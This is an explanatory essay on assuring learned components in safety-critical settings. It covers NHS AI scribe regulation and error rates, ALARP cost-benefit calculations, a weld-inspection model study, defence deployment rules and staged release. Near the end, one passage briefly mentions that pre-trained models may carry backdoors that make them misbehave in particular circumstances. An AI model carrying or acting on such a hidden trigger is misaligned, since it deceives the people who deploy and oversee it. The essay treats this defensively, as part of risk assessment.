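*AI scribes* listen to a consultation, transcribe it and draft the notes or a letter. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that 27 such products are in use. They come under two clinical safety standards, which apply to NHS digital products in general. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* sets out the difference:

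- **DCB0129** covers manufacturers. They must manage clinical risks in proportion, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer for the whole of development.
- **DCB0160** covers the hospitals, surgeries and other care organisations that use the product. They must assess and manage the risks of using it in their own setting.

Suppliers must submit a risk management plan, a safety case and a hazard log, according to NHS England's *Clinical Safety*. The log must record each hazard's discovery, assessment, control and later monitoring.

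The current versions, 4.2 and 3.2, date from 2018. NHS England acknowledges that they do not adequately address the new risks of AI, including AI scribes. Legally, health bodies need only "have regard to" them. Amendments that came into force in 2025 and 2026 allow future versions to bind both health bodies and IT suppliers. A consultation on revising both standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to the NHS's *Clinical Risk Management*.

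Version 3 of NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* adds controls for scribes in particular. An organisation should:

- appoint a clinical safety officer and complete its own safety case and hazard log
- obtain the supplier's safety case and evidence of accuracy
- train staff, and have them review and approve every output before anyone acts on it
- check that the product works for people with different accents
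- audit the notes and collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer
- limit any pilot to four months, without using it to avoid the other requirements

Suppliers must also build in safeguards against misuse. NHS England leaves organisations to define their own measures of accuracy.

In July 2026 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) decided which AI scribes count as medical devices (*Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, 2026). A product that only transcribes, summarises, drafts letters or suggests codes for a clinician to review is not a device. One that suggests diagnoses is a device, and so is an agent that saves its own notes and orders tests without review. A disclaimer does not exempt a product if the manufacturer makes medical claims for it elsewhere. The MHRA also puts design changes before warnings, as in the conventional order of controls.

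The Royal College of Physicians objects that even a summary involves judgement, because the software selects what is important enough to include. In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the college also warns that more responsibility for errors will fall on clinicians and hospitals. Suppliers previously had to register as makers of Class I devices, the lowest-risk class, to join NHS England's supplier list. Registration was a modest control, since only devices in Class IIa and above need outside certification. But device makers must also monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents to the MHRA, and the decision removes those duties for simple scribes.

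Much therefore depends on the clinician's review. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to health service leaders, makes users responsible for validating anything a scribe produces before they rely on it. Clinicians are better placed to do this than the warehouse supervisor was, because they took part in the consultation, have the skill to recognise an error and can correct the note. But they may lack time. According to Pplware, some doctors told the Guardian that checking every transcript cancels out the time the scribe saves.

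The most detailed error rates come from an experiment by Asgari and colleagues, summarised in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. Clinicians examined 12,999 sentences from 18 experimental set-ups. They found a rate of 1.47% for *hallucinations*, meaning statements with no basis in the original data, and 3.45% for omissions. They judged 44% of the hallucinations serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment.

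At those rates, if the errors were spread evenly, about one in eight 20-sentence notes would contain a serious hallucination. A doctor who caught 90% of these hallucinations would still approve a note containing one about once in every 80 notes, or roughly every three days at 25 consultations a day. The rates may not apply to the products the NHS uses. Omissions could be harder to catch, as unmarked cancers were for the radiologists.

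Reports from real use of AI scribes confirm that errors occur but provide less evidence of how often. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, an outpatient trial, 47% of the staff who answered a survey had noticed hallucinations, including invented drug allergies and blood pressures. A fifth of those staff noticed them frequently. In a pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians created 7,545 notes with a scribe and formally evaluated 356. Even if a random sample of 356 notes contained no serious errors, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one in 120 notes had a serious error.

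An average can also hide higher risk for some patients, as it did for the picker in the dark coat. A researcher at Uppsala University told the Guardian that errors are more likely when several people are present, when the patient has a complex history or when English is not the patient's first language. Audits therefore need to report these cases separately.

A conventional program could catch some errors before a clinician has to. One London doctor's scribe recorded that she had advised a patient to continue taking Prozac, a drug that nobody had prescribed or mentioned. A program that searched the transcript for every drug named in the note could have flagged the error, provided the transcript was accurate. Healthwatch England, the official patients' body, recorded another error, in which a scribe confused a prescribed drug with one that had a similar name. The program would have missed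 this error if the wrong name was already in the transcript, because the note and the transcript would have matched.

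## How is "reasonably practicable" judged for a learned component?

A hospital could install a program that checks every drug named in an AI scribe's note against the transcript. The program would catch some errors and miss others, and it would cost money. To decide whether the hospital has to install it, safety engineers follow the same procedure as for a guard on a machine:

1. Apply recognised good practice for the hazard.
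2. List the further measures that could reduce the risk.
3. Estimate how much risk each measure would remove and what it would cost.
4. Adopt every measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

A learned component complicates every step of the procedure, which also works badly if the owner leaves it until the end. The 61508 Association complains that hazardous industries typically treat ALARP as a formality once the design is complete, when engineers merely confirm that no simple improvements remain. The decision that most affects the risk is often whether to use a learned component at all, and the owner makes it at the start.

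### Good practice is still unsettled

An engineer who has to guard a power press can look up what good practice requires. For learned components, the nearest equivalent guidance includes two international documents from 2024, ISO/IEC TR 5469 and ISO/PAS 8800.

TR 5469 covers learned components that perform safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and the use of AI to develop safety functions. It is a technical report, so it contains guidance but no requirements. It may still carry legal weight, because courts take such documents as a guide to how the profession views its practice, whether or not the contents are mandatory (Ladkin, 2024, *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*). An owner who departs from TR 5469 should therefore be ready to explain why.

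Ladkin mainly objects that TR 5469 does not describe every kind of AI system. The report assumes that a trained model holds knowledge about the application and a conventional algorithm queries it. Engineers can then often assure the algorithm under IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. This description fits the warehouse robot reasonably well, because hand-written software uses the network's marks to set the speed. NASA's experiments with a modified F-15 fighter do not fit it. In those, a neural network adjusted the flight controls so that the pilot could keep flying after damage. The network was part of the controller, and its errors could directly change how the aircraft moved.

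ISO/PAS 8800 contains requirements for road vehicles. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through them for a network that reads traffic signs. Developers must justify their choice of technology, take "sufficient" measures against its errors and argue that the measures are effective. They must also set the target figures themselves, by deciding how many stop signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles, estimating how many it will meet, and calculating from this how often the network has to be right.

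In Hawkins's example, the network must detect a stop sign in 95% of video frames once the car is within 80 metres. It must place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position, and fewer than 1% of frames may contain a false detection. Another manufacturer could follow the same requirements and arrive at weaker figures.

Bloomfield and colleagues observe that assurance for new technology increasingly sets objectives without prescribing how to meet them. This makes sense while methods are changing, but the owner loses the shortcut that good practice normally provides. An inspector can see whether a press has the usual guard, but has to assess a developer's whole argument to decide whether the developer's measures are "sufficient".

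The owner also has to expect the standard to rise. The 61508 Association notes that regulators ask for good practice rather than best practice, but that today's best practice tends to become good practice fairly quickly.

### Which measures belong on the list?

The 61508 Association asks who has to propose further measures, and what happens if nobody can think of one. With a learned component, the more common problem is that there is always another measure to try. The owner of the warehouse robots could collect more images, change the network's design, train it for longer or combine several networks, but could not tell beforehand which of these would help. A practical rule is to keep trying while the results on validation images keep improving by a worthwhile amount, and to record what was tried and why the work stopped.

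Such a record can show that the developers made a serious effort with the network, but it doesn't cover measures outside the network, such as a lower speed limit or a fence, which may remove more risk for less money. Those measures also belong on the list, as does a design with no learned component.

### Putting a price on a measure

For fatal accidents, the 61508 Association sets out a calculation that converts risk into money. The yearly benefit of a measure is

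V × (N₁ × r₁ + N₂ × r₂ + …),

where V is the value of preventing one death, N is the number of people in a group and r is the reduction in each person's yearly risk of death. Groups with different exposure, such as pickers and maintenance staff, have separate terms. The owner multiplies the result by a *disproportion factor*, and rejects the measure only if it costs more than that. Any money that the business saves by avoiding an accident also counts as a benefit, but without the factor.

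According to the 61508 Association, HSE suggests a factor between 2 and 10, rising with the level of risk. In 2019, the association recommended a factor of 5 and a value of £2.2 million per death prevented.

The £100 bumper switch would cut each picker's yearly risk of death from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 100,000. If 100 pickers share the floor with 20 robots, the switches would prevent 0.001 deaths a year, worth £2,200, or £11,000 when weighted by a factor of 5. They cost £2,000 in total, so the owner has to fit them. Fitting each robot with a £30,000 sensor that has the same effect and lasts ten years would cost £60,000 a year. That is 27 times the unweighted benefit, so the owner could reject the sensors.

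A second person-detecting network that costs £10,000 a year is harder to judge. If it removed the whole risk, the benefit would be £4,400 a year, or £22,000 with the factor, and the owner would have to install it. If the same images defeated both networks, there would be no benefit. The decision depends only on whether the second network would remove more than about 45% of the risk, but even that may take a long trial to establish.

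An owner who doubts a measure's benefit must still prove that its cost is grossly disproportionate to that benefit before rejecting it. But the owner should not have to install everything that might conceivably help, since a second network could cause needless stops and other new risks. A cautious owner would compare the cost with the largest benefit that the evidence makes credible.

### Three ways to inspect a weld

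In *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025), Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues carry out such a calculation for a real network that classifies radiographs, the X-ray pictures inspectors use to find hidden defects in welds. The four classes are no anomaly, cracking, porosity (gas pockets in the metal) and lack of penetration (weld metal that does not fill the full depth of the joint). The researchers tested the network on 246 images. Three of the five researchers are affiliated with HSE, but the paper is not official guidance.

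| True state | Images | Right answers | Defects called sound | Other wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of penetration | 60 | 60 | none | none |
| Porosity | 45 | 37 | 7 | 1 (lack of penetration) |
| Cracking | 64 | 62 | 2 | none |
| Sound | 77 | 72 | not applicable | 5 (4 porosity, 1 cracking) |

The network was right on 94% of the images, but it called nine of the 169 defective welds sound. The researchers compared three strategies:

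- An inspector reads every radiograph, at £350 each, and by assumption never makes a mistake.
- The model reads every radiograph, and the owner repairs whatever it reports.
- In the hybrid strategy, the model reads every radiograph and passes those it classifies as cracking or lack of penetration to the inspector. The owner acts on the model's answer for the rest.

Repairs cost £1,000 for cracking, £500 for porosity and £3,000 for lack of penetration. Failure from an unrepaired lack of penetration costs £97,500 on average, based on a 75% chance of a minor failure such as a leak, at about £50,000, and a 25% chance of a major one such as a rupture, at an average of £240,000. An unrepaired crack costs half of that £97,500, and unrepaired porosity costs a tenth of it.

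The researchers also had to allow for errors that happened not to occur in the test, so their method in effect adds one imaginary image for each combination of true state and model answer. The model missed 2 of 64 cracked welds in the test, so the calculation uses 3 in 68. It missed none of the 60 welds that lacked penetration, so the calculation uses 1 in 64.

For a cracked weld, the hybrid strategy can then go three ways:

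- With a probability of 3/68, the model calls the weld sound and it fails. This contributes 3/68 × £48,750, or £2,151.
- With a probability of 64/68, the model reports a serious defect, the inspector confirms the crack and the owner repairs it. This contributes 64/68 × £1,350, or £1,271.
- With a probability of 1/68, the model reports porosity, and the repair crew finds the crack. The owner pays for both repairs, which contributes £22.

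The total is about £3,443. Di Francesco and colleagues obtained £3,441 by simulation. Their results for all four states, rounded to the nearest pound, are:

| True state | Inspector | Model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracking | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porosity | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

The hybrid strategy is cheapest for sound welds and the inspector is cheapest for every kind of defect. The best choice therefore depends on how many welds are sound. On a sound weld, the hybrid saves £306 compared with the inspector. If the three defects are equally common, a defective weld costs £3,516 on average under the hybrid and £1,850 with the inspector, a difference of £1,666. For a share *p* of sound welds, the hybrid is cheaper if

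306 × p > 1,666 × (1 − p),

which means that p must exceed 84.5%. If all the defects were porosity, the threshold would be 82.4%, and if all were cracking, 87.2%. The model on its own is never the cheapest when the defects are equally common.

The cost table shows £2,283 for porosity under the hybrid, but the listed costs and test results give about £2,032. Correcting this lowers the threshold slightly, to just under 84%.

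### Defects that never reach the inspector

In the hybrid strategy, an inspector sees a radiograph only if the model has reported a serious defect. The inspector therefore cannot catch the most dangerous error, which is the model classifying a cracked weld as sound.

In a batch of 1,000 welds at the 84.5% threshold, 155 are defective. The inspector would read about 133 radiographs instead of 1,000. The model would call 11 or 12 defective welds sound: about eight with porosity, two with cracks and one that lacked penetration. The inspector would not see the radiographs of these welds, so could not catch the errors, however skilled.

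The inspector does catch false alarms, so the hybrid costs less than the model alone on sound welds, where it avoids needless repairs. It costs more on cracked welds, where the owner usually pays £350 to confirm that the model was right.

The owner could also send the inspector a random 5% of the radiographs that the model classifies as sound. In this batch that would add about 39 readings and cost roughly £13,500. The inspector would catch only about one in 20 of the missed defects, but over many batches the readings would show how often the model misses defects in use.

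### How much is another test worth?

Verifying the model costs money too, and Di Francesco and colleagues use *value of information* to decide how much to spend. The value of a test is the expected cost of the best strategy chosen now, minus the average expected cost if the owner can choose again after seeing the results, so a test that could not change the choice has no value.

The model missed no lack-of-penetration defects in 60 images, but allowing for a miss rate of one in 64 adds about £1,520 to the expected cost of each weld with this defect. The inspector is therefore cheaper for now. The model would be cheaper if its true miss rate were below about one in 290, and on the study's assumptions the chance of that is just under one in five. If a perfect test showed a rate that low, the owner would switch to the model and save nearly £170 per radiograph on average. Weighted by the chance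 of that result, the saving makes the test worth about £33 per radiograph, or £3,300 for 100.

Di Francesco and colleagues give a higher figure, £5,107 per 100 radiographs that show a lack of penetration. Their inputs give nearly the same figure if we assume that the perfect test also reveals how much a failure would cost, which no test of the model could do. They present the figure as an upper limit because real tests leave some doubt. They would not consider it worth paying a laboratory more than £5,107 to verify the model for such a project.

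This limit is low compared with the price of convincing evidence. To show with 95% confidence that the model misses fewer than one in 290, testers would need to run it on about 870 images of this defect without a miss. If an inspector had to confirm each image for £350, the test would cost about £300,000. By this reasoning, it would be worth the money only to an owner who expected at least 6,000 welds with the defect.

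For sound welds, further testing has zero value, because the hybrid remains the cheapest strategy whatever the tests are expected to show. Di Francesco and colleagues conclude that owners should test where the results could change a decision, which is not necessarily where they are most uncertain. This advice is useful for dividing a testing budget, but an owner who must convince a regulator that the risk is tolerable may still need evidence that would not change the choice of strategy.

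### Does the weld study amount to an ALARP argument?

Di Francesco and colleagues say that model risk has reached ALARP when the cost of further verification would exceed its benefits. Their test applies no disproportion factor.

Reading every radiograph is the safety measure here, and the hybrid strategy would remove part of it. If we multiply the cost of failures by the factor and repeat the calculation, the hybrid needs a much higher share of sound welds.

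| Disproportion factor | Hybrid acceptable if the share of sound welds exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 84.5% |
| 2 | about 92% |
| 5 | about 97% |
| 10 | about 98% |

These thresholds are somewhat too strict, because the factor should apply only to harm to people, and the study does not separate injuries from damage and lost production. The right threshold for a factor of 5 is therefore between 84.5% and about 97%, depending on how much of the £97,500 is for harm to people.

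Expressing all harm as money also prevents comparison with HSE's limits on individual risk, because an expected cost per weld does not show who might die or how likely that is. Di Francesco and colleagues reply that the method works equally well with other models of the consequences. They also say the documents an owner compiles should include evidence that the remaining risk is tolerable, but their example does not include any.

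The researchers acknowledge that a perfect inspector is unrealistic, but defend the assumption as the hardest benchmark for the model to beat. They add that the method can accommodate real error rates. Both replies are fair, but even a small error rate changes the ranking. If the inspector misses 2% of defects, whatever their type and independently of the model, using the model alone becomes the cheapest strategy when between 66% and about 96% of welds are sound. The hybrid strategy does badly because the inspector can now wrongly overrule the model, so it misses every serious defect that either of them misses.

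The inspector's mistakes are also a reason to consider a fourth strategy, in which the inspector reads every radiograph and looks again if the model reports a defect that the inspector did not report. Adelard suggests this kind of arrangement for decisions that operators now make alone, with the operator still making the final decision.

With the same 2% miss rate and 1,000 welds at the old threshold, the second looks would cost about £30,000. If the model's misses were unrelated to the inspector's and the second look were always correct, they would prevent failures with an expected cost of about £156,000. The model and the inspector may well both miss defects in hard images, which would reduce the benefit, but it would have to fall to about a fifth of that estimate before it only matched the cost. An ALARP argument that omitted this option would be incomplete.

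The study also assumes that the test images represent later use. They came from an earlier research project, and a new site may have different steel, equipment or welders. The imaginary images account for the test's small size but not for these differences. If the model missed each kind of defect twice as often at the new site, the threshold would rise from 84.5% to about 92%, even without a disproportion factor.

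Di Francesco and colleagues reply that owners have to monitor the model and reassess the risk, because changing conditions can alter which strategy is best. Monitoring helps only once the model is in use, so the owner would also need test images from the new site before starting.

The researchers looked for signs that the network was using the right part of the picture. They took a radiograph that it had correctly classified as showing lack of penetration and changed the pixels step by step until the network classified the weld as sound. The changed pixels included those in the dark line where weld metal was missing, which is where an inspector would look. This makes the network's classification of that image more credible, but it provides no error rate for the calculation.

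Some of the assumptions make the model look worse than it is. The calculation assigns the full cost of a failure to every missed defect, although standards for pressure vessels allow some porosity, depending on its size. A real owner would need the probability that each kind of missed defect leads to a failure.

### What does the system have to beat?

The calculation needs something to compare the new system with. Suppose a warehouse now uses fork-lift trucks with drivers, and each of its 100 pickers has a 1 in 20,000 chance per year of being killed by a truck. Robots guided by a neural network would reduce that risk to 1 in 40,000. Simpler robots in fenced lanes would reduce it to 1 in 200,000, but would cost £15,000 a year more than the neural-network robots.

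The robots with the network are safer than current practice, and their risk is well below HSE's upper limit for workers, but they still fail the ALARP test. The fenced robots would prevent 0.002 more deaths a year, worth £4,400, or £22,000 when multiplied by a disproportion factor of 5. The extra cost is £15,000, so the owner has to choose the fenced robots, even though an ordinary cost-benefit comparison would have rejected them.

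Other rules do use current practice as the baseline. French railway engineers use GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*), which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as comparable existing ones. Developers of automated vehicles speak of a *positive risk balance*, meaning fewer crashes on average than human drivers cause. The network-guided robots would pass both kinds of test.

Such rules give the owner a fixed target and prevent a new system from increasing overall risk. But they do not require the owner to adopt a cheap improvement once the target is met, and an overall comparison can hide a transfer of risk. A fleet of automated cars could cause fewer deaths in total while killing more cyclists. The rules also cannot be applied where no comparable system exists. ALARP still can, because the owner compares the available designs with one another.

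One weakness of ALARP is that owners can apply its arithmetic in reverse to justify a less effective control. An owner who already has an effective control proposes to replace it with a cheaper, less effective one because the money saved outweighs the added risk. Safety engineers call this *reverse ALARP*, and HSE objects to it. The law requires owners to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and an owner who has been operating the better control has already shown that it is practicable. This objection does not apply to a cheaper control that protects people at least as well.

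The weld study could be used to justify this kind of switch, because its baseline is an inspector who never misses a defect. If 99% of welds are sound, reading all 1,000 radiographs in a batch would cost about £300,000 more than the hybrid strategy and prevent about £18,000 in expected failure costs. The ratio is about 17, above the top of HSE's suggested range, so the owner of a new yard could reasonably argue that full inspection was grossly disproportionate. An owner whose inspectors already read every radiograph would be removing a working control to save money, and would also have to overcome HSE's objection.

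The choice of baseline matters even when a learned component cannot cause harm, because safe outputs alone do not justify using AI instead of a conventional system. In its report for ONR, Adelard expects the use of AI to be hard to justify if a conventional system can already do the task adequately and reliably.

The case for using a learned component is stronger for tasks that no conventional system or human team could practicably perform, such as finding early signs of failure in very large sets of plant data. For these tasks, though, there may be no independent way to tell when the component is wrong. Adelard suggests the owner may have to restrict it to a known set of safe outputs, which could remove much of the benefit that justified using it.

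## When should the system not be deployed?

An owner may have three reasons not to deploy a system. The risk may be *intolerable*, meaning it is known to be above the limit. It may be tolerable but *not yet ALARP* (as low as reasonably practicable), because the owner has left out a practicable safety measure. Or it may be *unproven*, because nobody can show whether it is above or below the limit.

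A system whose risk is intolerable has to be redesigned or stay switched off. A system whose risk is not yet ALARP can start work once the owner adds the missing measure, such as the £100 bumper switch. An unproven system needs evidence, and the owner has to decide how much risk people may face while testers collect it.

The usual difficulty with learned components is that their risk is unproven. Suppose the warehouse owner tests the network on 3,000 crossings and it misses nobody. The owner can then claim with 95% confidence that it misses at most one crossing in 1,000. Under the earlier assumptions, that puts a picker's yearly risk of death at no more than about 1 in 570. The true risk may be a hundred times lower, but the test doesn't show whether it is below HSE's limit for workers, which is 1 in 1,000. Another 2,300 crossings without a miss would bring the upper bound below that limit.

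### Who has to prove what

The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 4* (2024), part of the safety rules for the British armed forces, places the burden of proof on whoever controls the activity, the same burden that *Edwards* placed on the mine owner. An owner who has no idea of the risk cannot meet that burden, and cannot use as a defence the fact that nobody has shown the robot to be dangerous.

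The Ministry of Defence directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) likewise requires project teams to show that an AI component meets its performance targets, with a level of confidence that matches the risk if it fails. Where uncertainty is unavoidable, such as on a fast-changing battlefield, the risk owner must understand it and explain it to everyone involved in operating the system.

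An owner can usually collect evidence about a new system without fully releasing it, in ways that expose fewer people or nobody. If the only choices were full release and none at all, the burden of producing evidence before use would be circular, because the best evidence comes from using the system.

### Five questions for each hazard

The statements in Adelard's report for ONR about what can and cannot be justified fit into a sequence of five questions, though the report does not set out a decision procedure itself. The owner should work through the questions separately for each hazard, because a system may be easy to defend against one hazard and impossible to defend against another.

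1. **Is there a conventional alternative?** If one does the task adequately, the owner should normally use it. If there is none, the learned component stays in consideration, but the later questions become harder. No conventional system can take over when it fails, so control will probably have to pass to a person, who may be unable to tell that anything is wrong.
2. **Can the outputs be bounded so that every one of them is safe?** If so, the owner can tolerate the component's failures and go straight to the fifth question. If not, something has to catch the dangerous outputs.
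3. **Is there an independent monitor, and a safe state that the system can reach in time?** If either is missing, protection depends on an operator.
4. **Can an operator notice the problem and act in time?** If not, the owner has to slow the system down or reduce its autonomy, then ask again. Otherwise the safety case must rely on the component itself.
5. **Does the benefit outweigh the remaining risk?** If not, the owner should not deploy the system, however good its controls are.

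An owner who answers "no" to the second, third and fourth questions has a weak case for deployment. Adelard considers it infeasible at present to make a learned component as reliable as conventional software. It calls the difficulty of defining correct behaviour and the limits of testing "effectively insurmountable" for all but the simplest applications. The owner can then argue only that the component prevents much more harm than it could cause.

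That argument can work for a robot that handles radioactive waste, if its failures do little harm and are safe to recover from. If a failure or the recovery from it would be far more dangerous than the original job, Adelard thinks the owner would need so much confidence in the component that they probably couldn't justify using it.

The table applies the questions to two invented systems in a power station. One adjusts a single cooling-water valve to keep the temperature steady. The other plans and carries out work across the whole plant, such as starting pumps and isolating pipes.

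| Question | Valve controller | Plant-wide planner |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional alternative? | Yes, but it lets the temperature vary more, which strains the pipes | None that handles so many systems at once |
| Bounded outputs? | Yes, mechanical stops keep the flow within a range that is always safe | No, there are too many possible sequences of actions |
| Monitor and safe state? | Not needed for this hazard | Only a full shutdown, which is costly and can create hazards of its own |
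| Operator in time? | Not needed for this hazard | No, the purpose of one step may be clear only several steps later |
| Benefit greater than risk? | Yes, if trials confirm that the pipes last longer | Nobody can say |
| Decision | Deploy, provided the trials show a worthwhile gain | Do not let it act; it may suggest plans that engineers check first |

A component that keeps learning after release is even harder to defend. Nobody can predict how each new input will change its behaviour, so the evidence collected before release soon stops applying. Adelard would limit such components to uses where the owner can tolerate anything they might ever do, which means they have to pass at the second question.

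The decision also depends on where the component came from. Developers often start from a *pre-trained model*, which another company has trained on general data, and adapt it to their own task. They may know little about the original data or code, and the model could contain a *backdoor*, a hidden flaw that makes it misbehave in particular circumstances. Adelard accepts that the risk of using such a model may still be ALARP where the hazard is low and building an equivalent would take disproportionate effort. An owner who cannot find out what data the model was trained on would struggle to make the same case for a serious hazard.

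### Who may accept the risk in defence

The British armed forces have unusually explicit rules about who makes the final decision on whether to deploy a system. Under JSP 936, every use of AI within its scope receives a rating that combines the likelihood and impact of harm. The Ministry of Defence calls this "ethical risk", a term that includes physical injury. The rating determines how senior the decision-maker must be.

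| Risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The ministry's Second Permanent Secretary, one of its most senior officials, or exceptionally a minister |
| Major | A body with oversight of the whole of defence, such as the ministry's investment approvals committee |
| Moderate or minor | The defence organisation responsible for the project, which may delegate the decision |

For components rated major or above, the project should also record why it chose AI over existing technology and get that reasoning agreed, so that someone other than the developer considers whether a conventional alternative would work.

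The rating has a weak point, because it calculates residual risk as if all the controls were in place and "working as intended". Engineers can often check that assumption for a conventional guard, but for a guard behind a learned component it may hide most of the risk. In the fog example, retraining the network cut the scanner's coverage to 42%. An owner who still assumed 99% would understate the residual risk by a factor of 58, and might let a local manager make a decision that belonged with the Second Permanent Secretary. The rating is safer if it uses the coverage that the evidence supports.

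Under the general safety rules in JSP 815, the Ministry of Defence also requires work to stop if the risk is very high, except on rare occasions when continuing is essential to an urgent military task. The senior leader, duty holder or other person who owns the risk must then formally consider and acknowledge it. If the risk is high, people should consider stopping, and a commander or the head of a base may accept the risk. If the risk is medium, people should look for better controls and other ways of working.

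How much risk is tolerable can depend on the circumstances. The Ministry of Defence says that a risk in the unacceptable region can be justified only exceptionally, and gives combat and saving a life as examples. A commander might therefore refuse to use a mine-clearing robot in a training exercise but accept it under fire, even though it is no safer there, because the alternative would be to send a soldier.

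JSP 936 uses the word "must" many times, but projects that cannot meet a requirement may depart from it if they assess and manage the extra risk. A cover note calls the directive an "aiming point" because many of the tools it relies on are still in development. The Ministry of Defence accepts that some ideas for AI systems might be impossible to deliver safely, but thinks it much more likely that a team can develop or modify a system until it is acceptable.

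### Article 9 and UL 4600

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" through design. They must then control the risks they cannot eliminate, inform the organisations that will use the system and, where appropriate, train them. The remaining risk must be judged acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole.

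The phrase "technically feasible" does not mention cost, so it is closer to the British duty to do what is "practicable" than to ALARP. However, the Act sets no figure for acceptable risk. Article 9 will take effect on the same postponed dates in 2027 and 2028 as Article 14's duty of human oversight.

UL 4600, an American standard for driverless cars and other autonomous products, requires a safety case but does not set a pass mark either. Under both sets of rules, the developer has to choose a limit and defend it. HSE's figures for individual risk at least give an owner limits that a system can fail to meet.

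### Options short of refusal

An owner with an unproven system can often narrow the operational design domain (ODD) until it excludes the hazard in doubt. The Ministry of Defence suggests limits on place, time or function. The warehouse robots might run only in the fenced lane, only at night, or only with empty shelves. Someone then has to check that the robots stay within those limits, and JSP 936 requires monitoring of the operating environment for this reason.

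A system proven in one setting may need to be proven again when its owner moves it to another. If the armed forces buy a civilian robot, they must identify the difference between the conditions it was designed for and those it will meet, which the Ministry of Defence calls the "military delta", and then test how far its performance drops. A delivery robot with an excellent record on city pavements might be unproven on a muddy track, where someone may also be trying to deceive it.

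Another option is to let the component advise while people act. Adelard suggests starting with a human in command, so that the component does only what it is asked, before giving it more autonomy. This removes the hazard of a sudden wrong action, but wrong suggestions can still mislead people, and have misled even experienced radiologists. JSP 936 therefore recommends identifying the operator's other sources of information to find out how much influence the advice will have. If the operator has no other sources, the component may in effect be making the decisions.

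The owner can also run the component alongside the existing system, giving it live data but only logging its output. This is often called *shadow running*. The warehouse owner could mount cameras on the current fork-lift trucks and record what the network would have reported while drivers continue to steer. Radio tags on the pickers would show where they actually were, so that the owner could check the network's reports.

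Six months of this trial would cover about 440,000 crossings if people cross in front of the trucks as often as they would cross in front of the robots. If the network missed nobody, the owner could claim with 95% confidence that it misses at most one crossing in 147,000, which would put a picker's yearly risk of death below about 1 in 83,000. The trial would not expose anyone to extra risk.

Shadow running can't show how the system's own actions would change events. A picker may wait for a truck because she can see its driver looking at her, but step out in front of a robot because she expects it to stop. If a robot brakes early, the scene in front of it a second later will also differ from the one the truck's camera recorded. JSP 936 requires project teams to analyse and deal with such differences between the test and final environments. Even after a successful shadow trial, the owner still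 has to test a few robots on the floor.

### What staged release can prove

In a *staged release*, the owner starts with a small number of systems and adds more if nothing goes wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby's rule for aircraft software gives this a statistical basis. If engineers are already 95% confident in the design, *n* failure-free hours support about 10*n* more. Five such steps, starting from 10,000 hours of testing, would cover more than a billion hours.

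A short calculation reveals how much of this depends on the initial confidence. Let *p* be the engineers' confidence that the software has no dangerous faults. If it does have some, let *x* be the chance that it would have got through the first *n* hours anyway. Having seen no failure in those hours, the engineers can put the chance of getting through 10*n* more at

(p + (1 − p)x¹¹) / (p + (1 − p)x).

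Nobody knows *x*, so a cautious assessor uses whichever value gives the worst result.

| Confidence before the trial | Chance of getting through 10*n* more hours, at worst |
|---|---|
| 95% | 96% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 10% | 16% |
| None | No guaranteed minimum |

The trial itself adds little. Nearly all the assurance comes from the design reviews and analysis that came before it.

Bloomfield and Rushby warn that learned components may not qualify for this method. The network in the warehouse does not, because the owner knows that it sometimes misses people and so has zero confidence that it is free of dangerous faults. The method might still apply to the complete robot if a conventional scanner and brakes prevent collisions whatever the network does. The owner could then be fairly confident in the scanner and brakes before the first robot starts work, provided something else keeps the robots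 out of fog.

Without that initial confidence, the earlier formula gives the chance of getting through the next *t* crossings after *n* safe ones as *n*/(*n* + *t*). To be 95% sure of 1,000 more safe crossings, the owner must already have seen 19,000 without a failure. Splitting the release into smaller stages does not improve the odds, because the chances for the separate stages multiply to the same figure as for one large step.

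Staging the deployment reduces the number of people at risk before the owner notices a problem. Suppose a fault lets one crossing in 10,000 get past both the network and the scanner, and staff review the overhead video every four weeks. About seven people would cross undetected before the first review if all 20 robots were running, but probably one or none if only two were.

Evidence from one stage supports the next only if the two stages are similar. Adelard points out that a claim about a learned component's performance depends on how often each kind of input occurs, as well as on which inputs are possible. Adding ten more robots to the same floor changes little, but putting ten robots in a second warehouse with darker aisles is largely a new case. Retraining the network between stages also resets the count of safe crossings to zero.

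### Does waiting cost lives?

Refusing to deploy a system also harms people if the system would have been safer than what they use now. Bloomfield and Rushby put road deaths in the United States at about 35,000 a year. If driverless cars took over a tenth of the driving and caused 10% fewer deaths than human drivers, they would prevent about 350 deaths a year. If their makers held them back for five years to perfect them, about 1,750 more people would die during the delay.

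Herbert Diess took the opposite view when he was chief executive of Volkswagen. "A ratio of ten-to-one is nowhere near good enough," Bloomfield and Rushby quote him as saying. Germany has about 3,200 road deaths a year, and he thought that even 320 deaths due to driverless cars would be a disaster. Yet if those cars replaced all human driving, about 2,880 fewer people would die each year.

The disagreement is partly about whether a death the system causes should count the same as one it prevents. Diess was mostly describing how the public would react, and public reaction alone is a poor reason to let more people die. Better reasons for caution are that driverless cars will kill some people whom human drivers would not have killed, and that pedestrians have not agreed to take part in a trial. The same concern explains why HSE sets a stricter limit for the public than for workers.

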